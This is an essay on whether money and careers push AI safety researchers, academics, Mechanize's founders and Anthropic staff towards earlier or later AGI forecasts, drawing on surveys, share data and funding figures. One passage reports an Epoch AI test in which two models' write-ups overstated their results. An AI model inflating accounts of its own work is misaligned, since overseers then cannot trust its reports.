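People without safety funding have also moved their forecasts earlier, which suggests that the funding isn't mainly responsible for early dates. Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2022 and 2023. Between the two surveys, the median date for machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, while the whole safety field had an estimated 400 staff in 2022, so most of the respondents can't have worked in it. Toner likewise told Obsolete that estimates had shortened dramatically across the AI world, from many decades to between a few years and 20.

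This doesn't rule out other financial influences. Many AI researchers work for companies that benefit from excitement about AI, and forecasts by safety researchers may have influenced people outside the field. The release of ChatGPT between the two surveys is a simpler explanation.

The timing also doesn't fit a simple link between safety funding and predictions that AGI is near. In late 2022, the collapse of FTX and Open Philanthropy's pause on most new grants for existential risk left the field with less money, just as researchers began to expect AGI sooner. Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants more than tripled in 2025, yet at the end of that year Obsolete interviewed 20 people who study or advocate AI safety and governance and reported that most expected dangerous AI slightly later than they had a year before. The researcher Jeffrey Ladish said, "Thank God we have more time."

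They said this when White House advisers were using the apparent slowdown against them, so they had good reason to keep quiet. But none of them seems to have concluded that the field needed less support. Earlier dates and a large increase in money coincided only in 2026. Three periods are too few to prove much, especially as money might take years to affect beliefs.

### AI's record since 2019

A forecast that AGI is near can bring in a lot of money without being exaggerated. If the evidence supports a 20% chance of AGI within ten years, a group that says 20% is not exaggerating, even if that forecast brings it $10 million. Saying 60% would be an exaggeration even if AGI arrived in the eighth year. AI's progress since 2019 therefore can't prove that any particular forecast was reasonable when it was made, but it does show whether people who expected rapid progress were broadly right.

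Taylor relied heavily on Marcus's criticisms of deep learning, including that it could not reason. That objection has not held up. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, October 2026). In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The same month, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). Given these results, Krishnan's remark that imminent AGI was "effectively proven wrong" looks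 premature.

Taylor also thought that acting strategically in the world over about a month would be much harder for deep learning than playing Go. This doubt has held up better. According to Astral Codex Ten, the software tasks that AI could complete in February 2026 were only approaching a day in the time they take people. AI can now often do tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but that is still well short of a month.

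AI also struggles with original AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already had information about the human method. A system that can't do this work as well as people isn't AGI by most forecasters' definitions, even if it is very good at mathematics.

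The forecasts from around 2019 and 2020 therefore remain open, though some look much better than others.

| Forecast | Where it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 73% of technology executives in a survey Taylor cited: AGI within ten years, by 2029 | Uncertain. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance of meeting a stricter standard before 2028. The expert panel gives only about 20% by 2039 |
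| The organisation in Taylor's essay: AGI probably within 20 years, by 2039 | Likely according to Kokotajlo, who gave 76% by January 2037, and unlikely according to the expert panel |
| Cotra's report: a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and 50% by 2052 | Too cautious about the growth in effective compute. The dates themselves remain open |

Six years later, one participant in the discussion of Taylor's essay admitted to having been "way too bearish" about AI's practical and economic impact. People who promoted AI in 2019, whatever their incentives, had been right that most others underrated it. But the commenter still thought "AGI" might have been the wrong word for what was coming, and that some enthusiasts had made bad arguments.

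The executives' forecast is the most likely in the table to prove too early. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2029, nearly three-quarters of the executives will have been wrong, but they don't depend on AI safety grants for their income.

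## Which incentives push timeline estimates later?

People in AI safety can also have reasons to prefer a later date for AGI. A wrong prediction can damage a career, and a ten-year research programme is hard to justify if AGI is about to arrive. Some people may not want to believe that something so dangerous is close.

### The cost of naming a year

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. They couldn't, and governments cut AI funding in the 1970s and again around the end of the 1980s, partly because researchers had promised too much. Academics who remember these AI winters have good reason to avoid sounding like promoters.

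Academics may have a career incentive to predict later dates for AGI. A professor who wrongly predicts 2030 may have to explain the mistake to the colleagues who decide on promotions. Predicting 2060 carries less of this risk because the professor will probably retire before anyone can check.

There is some evidence that academics give later estimates. People replying to Taylor's essay pointed out that AI professors mostly gave later dates than nonprofit staff did, and AI Impacts found that AGI researchers expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than other AI researchers did. But selection, rather than incentives, could explain both gaps.

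Hong, Kubik and Solomon found that inexperienced stock analysts risked their jobs by straying from the consensus. If universities treat junior staff similarly, those staff will keep their AGI estimates close to their colleagues'. This pushes estimates later only while those colleagues expect AGI late, and their expectations can change quickly. The median date in the surveys by Grace and colleagues moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023.

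Policy organisations have a similar problem, because they depend on officials trusting them. Suppose an organisation gains B in credibility if it warns that AGI will arrive by 2030 and is right, and loses C if it is wrong. If it cares only about its credibility, it should give the warning only when its probability p satisfies

p > C/(B + C)

If a false alarm harms an organisation three times as much as a correct warning helps it, the organisation benefits on average from giving a warning only when it thinks the warning is more than 75% likely to be correct. An organisation that privately gives AGI by 2030 a 60% chance would then say nothing about that year, and outsiders might wrongly take its silence as doubt. The benefit of a correct warning may well be small, because there might be little time to use the credit once AGI has arrived.

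Organisations have good reason to worry about losing credibility if their predicted dates pass without AGI. In late 2025 White House advisers used one disappointing model to argue that the "doomers" had been wrong, although most of the predicted dates were still years away. A missed date around 2030 could be worse. Kokotajlo argued in 2025 that spending on the largest training run had grown about 300-fold in five years, and that the same growth again would mean a $500 billion run in 2030, which companies could not afford. If AI has not transformed the economy by then, he expects progress to slow. Todd has warned that a crash in AI shares would also shrink the wealth of many safety donors, just as people who had raised the alarm began to look foolish.

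These fears affect what organisations say more directly than what they believe. An organisation can reduce the risk by publishing a whole probability distribution, though hostile critics may still remember only the year. A forecast that gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2030, for example, also gives a 40% chance that it won't have arrived by then.

### Research that needs time

Suppose a new university centre for AI safety expects its first doctoral students to graduate in January 2033. Their chance of finishing before AGI arrives is 37% according to Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast and more than 80% according to the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. The director can therefore make a much better case for the centre by citing the panel.

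But the director needs only a reasonable chance that AGI will be late. Ord made the same point about writing books. His argument starts from a probability that readers can replace with their own, so they can check it even if they suspect that he wants there to be time to write another book himself.

Short fellowships have much less to lose when AGI seems close, and may attract more applicants and donors. The people who run a fellowship that mainly prepares participants for doctorates have more reason to hope AGI arrives late.

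Researchers who try to make today's models more reliable or less biased sometimes compete for money and attention with those trying to prevent a catastrophe from AGI, so they benefit if AGI seems remote. They may equally have chosen their work because they already thought AGI was remote.

MIRI's history shows that leaders of a long research programme do not always hold on to late AGI forecasts. Few organisations had a stronger incentive to believe there was still time for research, yet Yudkowsky gave up that belief in the early 2020s. However, he could turn to warning the public, an option a professor of mathematics might not have.

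### The wish for more time

It is unpleasant to believe that you and your family may die in a few years, so people who understand the risks of AGI might persuade themselves that it is further off. Jeffrey Ladish was relieved when progress seemed to slow in 2025, but there was also new evidence for a later date, so his relief may not have caused his belief.

If wanting AGI to be far away strongly affected people's estimates, those who thought AGI was likely to be catastrophic should tend to expect it later than those who thought it would go well. In the February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders, those who saw more risk tended to expect AGI slightly sooner. This is weak evidence against wishful thinking. An early AGI leaves less time to prepare, so people could reasonably think it more dangerous, and this link could hide a moderate amount of wishful thinking. The survey would also tend to miss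 people who cope with the fear by deciding that AGI is far away, because they are unlikely to become leaders in AI safety.

Other people would like AGI to come sooner. In 2025 Jaime Sevilla, who ran Epoch AI, said he had a selfish reason to prefer explosive economic growth from AI in ten years rather than twenty, because it might make a big difference to the health of his older relatives. Hope and fear may both distort forecasts, but we can't guess in which direction without knowing what each forecaster expects AGI to do.

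### Mechanize and the date that pays

The start-up Mechanize is a test of the simple rule that people predict whatever pays them. Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, all researchers from Epoch AI, launched it in April 2025 with the aim of automating all work, and started with software. Mechanize builds environments for training AI agents, each with a prompt, a working codebase and a grader that checks whether the agent did the task (Dina, 2026, *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*).

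In 2026 Mechanize raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million. By August, according to Dina, Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion to hire some of Mechanize's staff and license its technology. In September, IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) reported that Google had completed the hiring deal and Besiroglu and more than ten engineers had joined its AI division, Google DeepMind. Erdil now works there too.

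Erdil's timeline is longer than this alone might suggest. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a November discussion with Kokotajlo hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, an investor in Mechanize, Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. He gave around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo, who works at a nonprofit, put the chance above 50%. Erdil's date is later than forecasts like Kokotajlo's but earlier than that of the expert panel, which does not give AGI a 50% chance until the late 2050s.

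Erdil explained the disagreement in technical terms. Kokotajlo expects AI to speed up AI research so much that it could make perhaps ten years of progress in six months with roughly the same computers and data. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to give such a feedback loop more than a 10–20% chance of happening in the next three years.

The simple rule wrongly predicts Erdil's view, but a cynic could defend it by pointing to how Mechanize makes money. Google wanted better coding tools, which are valuable whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2060, so the founders could profit from automation without AGI being near. A company that sells training environments might prefer slow progress, because an AI that could improve itself rapidly might soon build its own environments. Believing that AGI is far off could also make the founders feel better about speeding up AI, since society would have more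 time to adapt.

These explanations are plausible, but a cynic could have explained a forecast of 2028 just as easily by saying that it would impress investors.

Before Erdil and Barnett announced their company, they recorded a discussion of their timelines, which Epoch AI described as differing by factors of two or three for important milestones. Erdil's median date for US economic growth to exceed 5% a year, presumably because of AGI, was about 2055–2060, while Barnett's was about 2035–2040. They had worked for the same nonprofit and were about to found the same company, so their financial interests can't easily explain a gap of twenty years. Those interests might still have shifted both forecasts in the same direction.

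Erdil's forecast has since moved earlier. Around the launch of Mechanize, he and Besiroglu told Patel they thought AGI was still three decades away, in about 2055. His median for full automation is now about 15 years earlier, although the two milestones may not be identical. This change fits the rule, because Erdil had founded an AI company and then joined a larger one, but AI had also advanced a great deal. The median among researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues moved by almost as much in a single year, although most of them had not made a similar career move.

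### What the founders and their critics say

Mechanize's critics were angry mainly because people from a group funded by safety donors were now trying to speed up AI. Holly Elmore, director of the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a "traitor", according to Fortune. Another critic thought the founders called technological change inevitable to escape moral responsibility for their part in it. On this view, the founders hold their beliefs because those beliefs let them do profitable work with a clear conscience.

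One of Mechanize's founders, who defended Yudkowsky against the charge of being influenced by money, conceded that the charge was more plausible against himself because he stood to make far more. But he said he had formed his main views on AI risk before he could profit from them, and pointed to his hundreds of sceptical comments and posts since at least 2023. He did not recall planning to start an AI company until very shortly before he helped found Mechanize. He added that if he only wanted money, he could have kept quiet or started a company that called itself safety-focused.

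The dates of those posts are good evidence that Mechanize did not create his views. His other points show that he was not lying for profit, but they do not rule out motivated reasoning. As one reader replied, motivated reasoning is largely self-deception, and people will give up a lot to keep a consistent story about themselves. Sevilla's case gives the founders some support, because he stayed at Epoch AI and also became more sceptical about AI risk as he learned more.

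This argument, like the one about MIRI's salaries, mostly concerns how dangerous AI is. The best evidence about the founders' timelines is still the discussion recorded before the launch, but it is imperfect because they may already have been planning the company.

### Which pressure is stronger?

The balance probably differs between employers. The last column of this table is a judgement, because nobody has directly measured how these pressures affect AGI forecasts.

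| Employer | Reasons to favour an early date | Reasons to favour a late date | Likely balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | Grants for urgent research, publicity | Standing among cautious colleagues, long doctorates and research programmes | Late |
| Policy organisations | Attention from officials and donors | Loss of credibility if a named year passes | Unclear, and may affect statements more than beliefs |
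| Safety research nonprofits | Donors who give faster when AGI seems near | Long research agendas, fear of a backlash | Early in 2026, but could reverse |
| Training programmes | Demand for people who can start work soon | Less point in training that takes years to pay off | Early for short courses, late for long ones |
| Frontier AI companies and their suppliers | Investors' enthusiasm | Discomfort about building something dangerous, sales that depend on gradual progress | Unclear |

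Safety nonprofits currently seem to have stronger incentives to give early estimates than late ones, because Coefficient Giving is already spending faster, while the backlash over a missed date is mostly still to come. If 2030 passes without AGI and donors' AI shares have fallen in value, these nonprofits may find it safer to give later estimates.

Academics have the clearest incentives to give later estimates, because a distant date is better for their reputations and fits the length of their projects. How many years this adds to their forecasts is unknown. The two-decade gap that AI Impacts found is between research fields, not employers. Surveying company staff, professors and nonprofit leaders would help only if everyone were asked about the same milestone at the same time.

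Civil servants at government institutes might be cautious for fear of embarrassing a minister, or might stress urgency to protect a budget. No published set of their forecasts shows, even roughly, which is more common.

The pressure towards late dates is especially hard to measure because some people never publish a forecast. A junior professor who privately expects AGI by 2030 may publish nothing to avoid the risk of embarrassment, and a sceptic may think the question too silly to answer. Both will be missing from any collection of public predictions. Without knowing how many people of each kind have kept quiet, we can't tell whether published forecasts are earlier or later than what researchers believe.

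## Does owning AI company shares bias employees towards near-term AGI?

Staff at frontier AI companies usually have far more money at stake in AI's progress than people at universities or nonprofits, and those at Anthropic expect much faster progress than the public does. The money may not explain the belief, because a share's value depends on how one company performs, and that company could do well or badly whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2050.

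### From grant to sale

AI companies usually grant new employees equity on top of their salary. The grant may be stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, or restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver shares. Employees earn the grant gradually by staying at the company. This is called vesting, and it typically takes four years. An engineer who receives 40,000 units and leaves after two years might keep 20,000 and lose the rest.

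Even vested shares are hard to sell while a company is private. The company may occasionally arrange a tender offer, in which staff can sell some of their shares to investors at a set price. If the company lists on a stock exchange, a lock-up agreement usually stops staff from selling most of their shares for some months.

SightsIn Plus' *Why Anthropic Employees Are Refusing to Sell Their Shares* (2026) describes Anthropic's 2026 tender offer. Reuters reported on OpenAI's tender offer in October 2025, and The Information reported on Anthropic's 2025 buyback, a similar sale in which the company was the buyer.

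| Sale | Value of the company | What staff could sell, or did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic buyback, 2025 | $61.5 billion | Up to 20% of their equity and at most $2 million each, after two years' service |
| OpenAI tender offer, October 2025 | $500 billion | Sold $6.6 billion of shares, though OpenAI had authorised more than $10 billion |
| Anthropic tender offer, early 2026 | $350 billion | Sold less than the $6 billion that investors had lined up |
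| Anthropic listing, November 2026 | About $1.1 trillion at the offer price | Could sell about 10% of their shares on the first day |

Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026 and began trading on 19 November at an offer price of $83 a share. Its final prospectus lists 1.77 billion shares under option and 1.03 billion restricted stock units, together worth $232.5 billion at that price (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion*, 2026). The options have an average purchase price of $2.91 (Cameron, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, 2026), so buying all the shares would cost about $5 billion. That leaves an average of roughly $43 million for each of Anthropic's 5,300 or so employees.

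The average is misleading because a few hundred early employees own much of the total. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees have more than $10 million and that 600 have more than $100 million, so a typical employee may have about $10 million. The total includes unvested awards and possibly some held by former staff, but excludes shares that staff already owned outright. The Wall Street Journal reported that stock pay at OpenAI averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025.

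Most of Anthropic's employee wealth is still on paper. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reports that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, or about $4 million before tax for the average holding. The next large release is on 15 December, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), and others follow over the next year. An employee who decided tomorrow that AI was overvalued could not sell most of their shares for months.

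### What the shares depend on

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, closed their first day at $97.17 and ended the second at $88.30. Someone with the average holding of about 530,000 options and units lost nearly $5 million on paper on the second day, though there was no obvious news about AGI timelines. A MarketWatch columnist thought the price might keep drifting down just because many more shares would soon be for sale.

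Over longer periods, the share price depends on how much money investors expect the company to make. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. But its growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and Dina reports that this worried some investors.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) blames the slowdown partly on Anthropic's rivals, writing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that users disliked several of Anthropic's models that year and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Astra was a sign of fast progress in AI but bad news for Anthropic's shareholders. If a rival built AGI first, Anthropic's shares might lose most of their value. If AGI didn't arrive until 2050, they could still do very well in the meantime, as long as businesses kept paying for its coding tools.

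The value of the shares does depend on AI progress, though. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's central plan is to have AI build better AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it can't. It has also committed to spending about $800 billion on computing, which would be very hard to pay for if AI hit a long plateau. Employees therefore have a strong financial reason to hope that AI keeps improving quickly, but a much weaker one to care whether it reaches AGI by a particular date.

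Employees who own shares also have a reason to hope that AGI is safe, since their shares would be worth little to them after a catastrophe. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10–25%. The most comfortable belief for an Anthropic shareholder is that AI will soon be very powerful, Anthropic will lead and nothing will go badly wrong.

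Owning shares may therefore distort employees' beliefs about AI's dangers more than their beliefs about when AGI will arrive. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down the danger in its filing, whereas Nolan suggests that no company has ever given investors such wild warnings. Either way, the filing is weak evidence of what employees believe, because lawyers help to write these documents and companies must disclose serious risks.

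### Why keeping the shares says little about AGI

SightsIn Plus took the low turnout in Anthropic's 2026 tender offer as a sign that the people closest to the technology expect the company's models to stay ahead of competitors' models. That may be right, but we can't infer from it when they expect AGI.

Consider an invented example. An employee can sell a share today for 1 unit of money, or keep it. It will be worth 3 if the company succeeds and 0.4 if it doesn't. If p is the chance of success, keeping the share is worth more on average when

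3p + 0.4(1 − p) > 1

which means p must be above 23%.

Suppose the company has a 90% chance of success if AGI arrives by 2030 and a 40% chance if it doesn't. An employee who puts the chance of AGI by 2030 at 5% would give the company a 42.5% chance of success, and a colleague who puts it at 60% would give the company 70%. Both estimates are well above 23%, so both employees keep their shares, and an observer can't tell from this which of them thinks AGI by 2030 is more likely.

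How much employees sell could reveal slightly more about their views on AGI. Few people want to risk everything they own on one company, even at good odds. If the shares are their only wealth, and each doubling of their wealth matters equally to them, the sceptic should keep about 42% of the shares and the believer all of them. But the same difference could arise between two people who agree about AGI if one thinks less of the company's products or wants to buy a house.

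Fear of catastrophe slightly raises the chance of success needed to justify keeping a share. If a quarter of successes end in a disaster that makes money useless, and the alternative is to sell the share and spend the money now, keeping it is worthwhile above a 32% chance of success. Someone who expects AGI soon and thinks it will probably kill everyone has good reason to sell, so selling is not evidence that a person expects AGI late.

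Anthropic staff who kept their shares in the 2026 tender offer had done well on paper by the time of the listing, although AGI had not arrived. Anthropic's value had roughly tripled, but each share had gained less because the company had issued new ones.

Taxes and donations also make employees' share sales harder to interpret. An Anthropic employee wrote in an online discussion that many colleagues had probably used the proceeds of earlier sales to acquire more shares by exercising options, because the tax rules could then greatly increase how much they could donate later.

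### What Anthropic's staff expect

The best evidence on what staff at a frontier AI company believe comes from Anthropic. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked its employees and American adults mostly the same questions in August 2026. In the survey, 91% of responding staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff also expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

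This is not a survey of AGI dates. An AI that could make a great discovery in chemistry might still be unable to do many ordinary jobs, so a respondent could expect the discovery by 2030 and AI that can do those jobs much later.

The two samples are also rather different, as detailed in a Korean summary by Park (2026), *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*. The 1,334 employees, about a quarter of the company, answered an internal poll, and Sacher and colleagues did not weight their answers to match the whole workforce. The 10,980 members of the public came from an online panel weighted to match the American population. Between 12% and 21% of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question, and Sacher and colleagues excluded those answers. Employees did not have that option but could skip questions.

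None of this could plausibly produce a gap of 52 percentage points by itself. It could come from bias, selection or better information.

The experiments with law students and auditors show that having a side can change what people sincerely believe, and Anthropic's staff have a large financial interest in theirs. Because the company was asking the questions, they may also have given answers they thought would suit it. One result counts against the idea that they were simply promoting AI. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, with about equally strong links. Employees who wanted to make their product look good would have had reason to play down job losses.

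Of the American adults who gave an answer, 39% expected a Nobel-level discovery, compared with 91% of Anthropic staff. For selection alone to explain this gap, people who expected the discovery must have been about 16 times as likely as the others to join Anthropic, stay and answer the survey. But Anthropic does not recruit from the general public. If 70% of people with the right skills already expected the discovery, a factor of about four would be enough.

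A factor of four is easy to believe for the early staff. According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), most of them came from the AI safety community, where many people took near-term AGI seriously long before Anthropic's shares were worth much. They also own the most equity. So even if the richest employees expect AGI soonest, their wealth might not be the cause.

Anthropic's hiring may select for attitudes to money. *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) relays a report that interviewers ask candidates how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero. One candidate said anonymously online that they had answered that they would not be happy. The question could screen out people who care mainly about money, or only those who admit it, but it has little to do with when anyone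 expects AGI.

Anthropic's staff have better information because they see more of what AI can do. Fifty-nine percent of them said that AI cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of Americans who use AI at work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. It also tracks the same employees over time and finds that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools.

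Yet staff and the public largely agreed about what AI could already do. If staff were better informed only about today's models, the two groups should have disagreed about the present as well. Staff may instead know more about how fast models are improving, which is easier to judge for someone who has worked with several generations of models and seen some before release.

Direct experience of AI can also mislead people who have nothing to gain. Anthropic has reorganised its work around AI, and much of that work is programming, which AI does unusually well. Its employees could reasonably but wrongly assume that hospitals and law firms will change as fast.

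The survey cannot separate these explanations, but selection and experience could account for most of the gap even if owning shares has no effect. The public's forecast may also be the wrong one. In September, a second sample of adults raised its answer from 39% to 44%, and the mathematical results AI has produced since then make the staff's forecast look reasonable.

### Staff who risked their shares

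If owning shares makes people expect AGI sooner, giving them up might make people expect it later. Kokotajlo's case is one of the few that could test this. He joined OpenAI in 2022 and resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused could lose their vested equity. Kokotajlo refused, and the New York Times reported in June 2024 that this had put about $1.7 million at risk, the vast majority of his net worth.

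After Vox exposed the agreements in May 2024, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. Kokotajlo could not have counted on that when he refused to sign.

His forecasts barely changed when he left. In November 2023, while still at OpenAI, he gave a median of about four years for AI that could do 99% of fully remote jobs, which pointed to 2027. In June 2024, he gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2027. By early 2026 his median had moved to 2030, and he brought it forward again later that year.

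Before he worked at OpenAI, he already expected AGI much sooner than Cotra did, so the job can't have created that belief. More than a year after he left, he moved his forecast later, then changed direction. The shares' fading influence might explain the first change, though the delay counts against it, but it doesn't explain the second.

However, the case is weaker evidence than it first appears. OpenAI changed its policy so that he could keep the shares, so his financial stake may not have changed. Engel and Glöckner also found that people still favoured their former side after giving up the role. Someone willing to lose most of his wealth to speak freely is also probably less swayed by money than most of his former colleagues.

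The agreements are better evidence about what people say than about what they believe. A former employee who signed one could think OpenAI was reckless but have a strong financial reason to keep quiet. Anyone who counted only public statements would then underestimate how worried former staff were.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, giving up his shares, about two months before the company's listing. Nolan reports that on the day trading began, he joined more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's offices who wanted a ban on using AI to build ever more powerful AI. Leaving evidently did not persuade him that the danger was remote. But reporters are more likely to cover people who resign in alarm than people who quietly leave because they think AGI is 30 years away, so famous resignations can't show how leaving usually affects beliefs.

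No published study seems to have compared the same people's AGI forecasts before and after they joined or left an AI company. A single case such as Erdil's can't replace such a study, because AI also advanced a great deal while he was changing jobs.

### Does giving the shares away remove the stake?

Employees have argued among themselves about whether owning shares biases them. In late 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude. A reader of his announcement, Carlsmith (2025), *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, asked why he was comfortable taking equity, since he could lose huge sums if he concluded that further training was unsafe.

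Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real, especially for a decision as costly as dropping out of the race to build advanced AI. He still decided to accept the equity for the time being, because he wanted to be able to donate a lot and also cared about security, his family and the freedom to choose later jobs. He planned to live so that he would still be comfortable if he left or the shares lost their value.

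Another Anthropic employee said the value of the shares made almost no difference to his decisions, and he didn't think about it when he argued for things that would cost the company money. A reader replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them. The employee accepted that outsiders had no reason to take his word for it.

He had considered irrevocably committing all of his equity to charity, mainly to show others that it didn't bias him. Some of his colleagues have committed part of theirs. One had made a legally binding pledge to give half, the most that Anthropic would match. He said the company matches relatively early employees' donations three to one, on up to half of their equity, and later employees' donations one to one, on up to a quarter.

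These pledges reduce the personal stake but don't remove it. The table shows who benefits when a holding rises in value by $1, assuming the company's contribution rises with the share price. The last row leaves out any matching and reflects the seven co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity, as reported by Fore (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth…*.

| Holder | Extra money for the holder | Extra money for charity |
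|---|---|---|
| Employee with no pledge | $1.00 | $0 |
| Early employee who pledges half, matched three to one | $0.50 | $2.00 |
| Later employee who pledges a quarter, matched one to one | $0.75 | $0.50 |
| Co-founder who pledges 80% | $0.20 | $0.80 |

An early employee who pledges half their shares halves their own gain, but the total at stake for every $1 of shares rises to $2.50. If they care as much about the charities as about themselves, they have more reason to want a high share price and to believe claims that support it. Many donors will care even more if the money is going to AI safety. A pledge therefore works best against bias caused by greed, and may not reduce bias caused by the hope of doing good at all.

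Someone who gives away most of a large fortune still has a lot left. One estimate in August put Amodei's wealth at $15.5 billion. If he gave away 80% of it, he would still have $3.1 billion, and if that were all in Anthropic shares, a 10% fall in their price would cost him $310 million. A pledge also doesn't affect the co-founders' control of the company, because they hold 50.1% of the ordinary vote through a special share with no financial value, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

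But money matters less to people who already have plenty. An employee who has sold $4 million of shares can probably live comfortably whatever happens to the rest, and may find it easier to reach a conclusion that would cost them money than a new colleague with a mortgage and nothing vested. Selling early might therefore protect someone's judgement better than promising to donate later, particularly if the promise isn't binding.

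Anthropic treats ownership as a possible source of bias. It describes the trustees who will choose most of its board as "financially disinterested". It has not applied the same rule to the staff who test its models, and Carlsmith was unsure that it should. If only safety staff had to give up equity without equivalent pay in cash, strong researchers who also care about money might choose to work on making models more capable instead.

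Paying employees in cash instead of shares would still leave other sources of bias. The employee who dismissed the influence of his shares thought that his social circle, his secure, high-status job and the feeling of being an insider biased him much more.

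## How does dependence on a few donors affect safety organisations?

A safety nonprofit may depend on one donor for most of its payroll. If that donor cares when AGI will arrive, the director has a financial reason to be careful about what they say on the subject, even if they own no AI shares.

### How concentrated the money is

Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the philanthropic money that *AI safety funder bulletin* counted for 2025. The bulletin's November 2026 edition projects a share of about 54% for 2026.

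| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Moskovitz and Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Wealthy donors it advises |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Not stated |
| Astralis Foundation | Not published | $100 million | More than a dozen donors |
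| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million | Various |

The 2025 figure for Coefficient comes from its own grant lists, which show $324 million from its fund for transformative AI and $85 million from a fund for catastrophic risks more broadly. If none of the second fund's grants had been for AI, Coefficient's share would still have been 67%. The lists leave out some grants, so the true share could be higher. None of these figures include what companies and governments spend on their own safety staff.

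AI safety funding was as concentrated in 2025 as if it had come from 1.8 equal-sized funders, and the equivalent number will be about three in 2026. To calculate these figures, each funder's share of the total is squared, the squares are added up, and 1 is divided by the sum, which economists often use to measure concentration.

Some of the other rows also include Moskovitz's money. He is paying for $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and he promised about $5 million to the first round of a new fund, Lightcone Commons. Its evaluators include Yudkowsky and Soares, two of the best-known critics of the AI companies, who therefore help advise on where some of his money goes. Yudkowsky has, however, attacked Coefficient's past judgement.

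In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving acknowledged that it and Good Ventures held "a concentrated share" of the funding, and asked other donors to correct its blind spots. For example, it had been slow to expand technical research, while the smaller AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already paying for some. Coefficient also said it could usually find grants for outside donors that were two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants. That estimate may be generous, since Coefficient was trying to recruit those donors, but it implies that one donor's limits leave good projects short of money.

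### Living from grant to grant

A nonprofit's runway is how long it can keep operating if expected income doesn't arrive. Suppose a group spends $4 million a year, gets $3 million of that from one donor, and has $2 million in reserve. If the donor doesn't renew, the reserve will cover the gap for eight months. If the group first doubles its spending with more money from the same donor, the gap becomes $7 million a year and the reserve lasts less than four months.

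Many groups are now growing quickly. BlueDot Impact went from 6 staff to 20 in six months and plans to reach about 50 within another year. It has raised $71 million and received a three-year grant from Coefficient in 2025, so its funding is more secure than most groups'. Its own grants to new projects last only 6 to 12 months. Because funding decisions can take months, these projects have to look for their next donor almost immediately. Schmidt Sciences promised decisions on two 2026 funding calls by the summer but had not announced the results by November.

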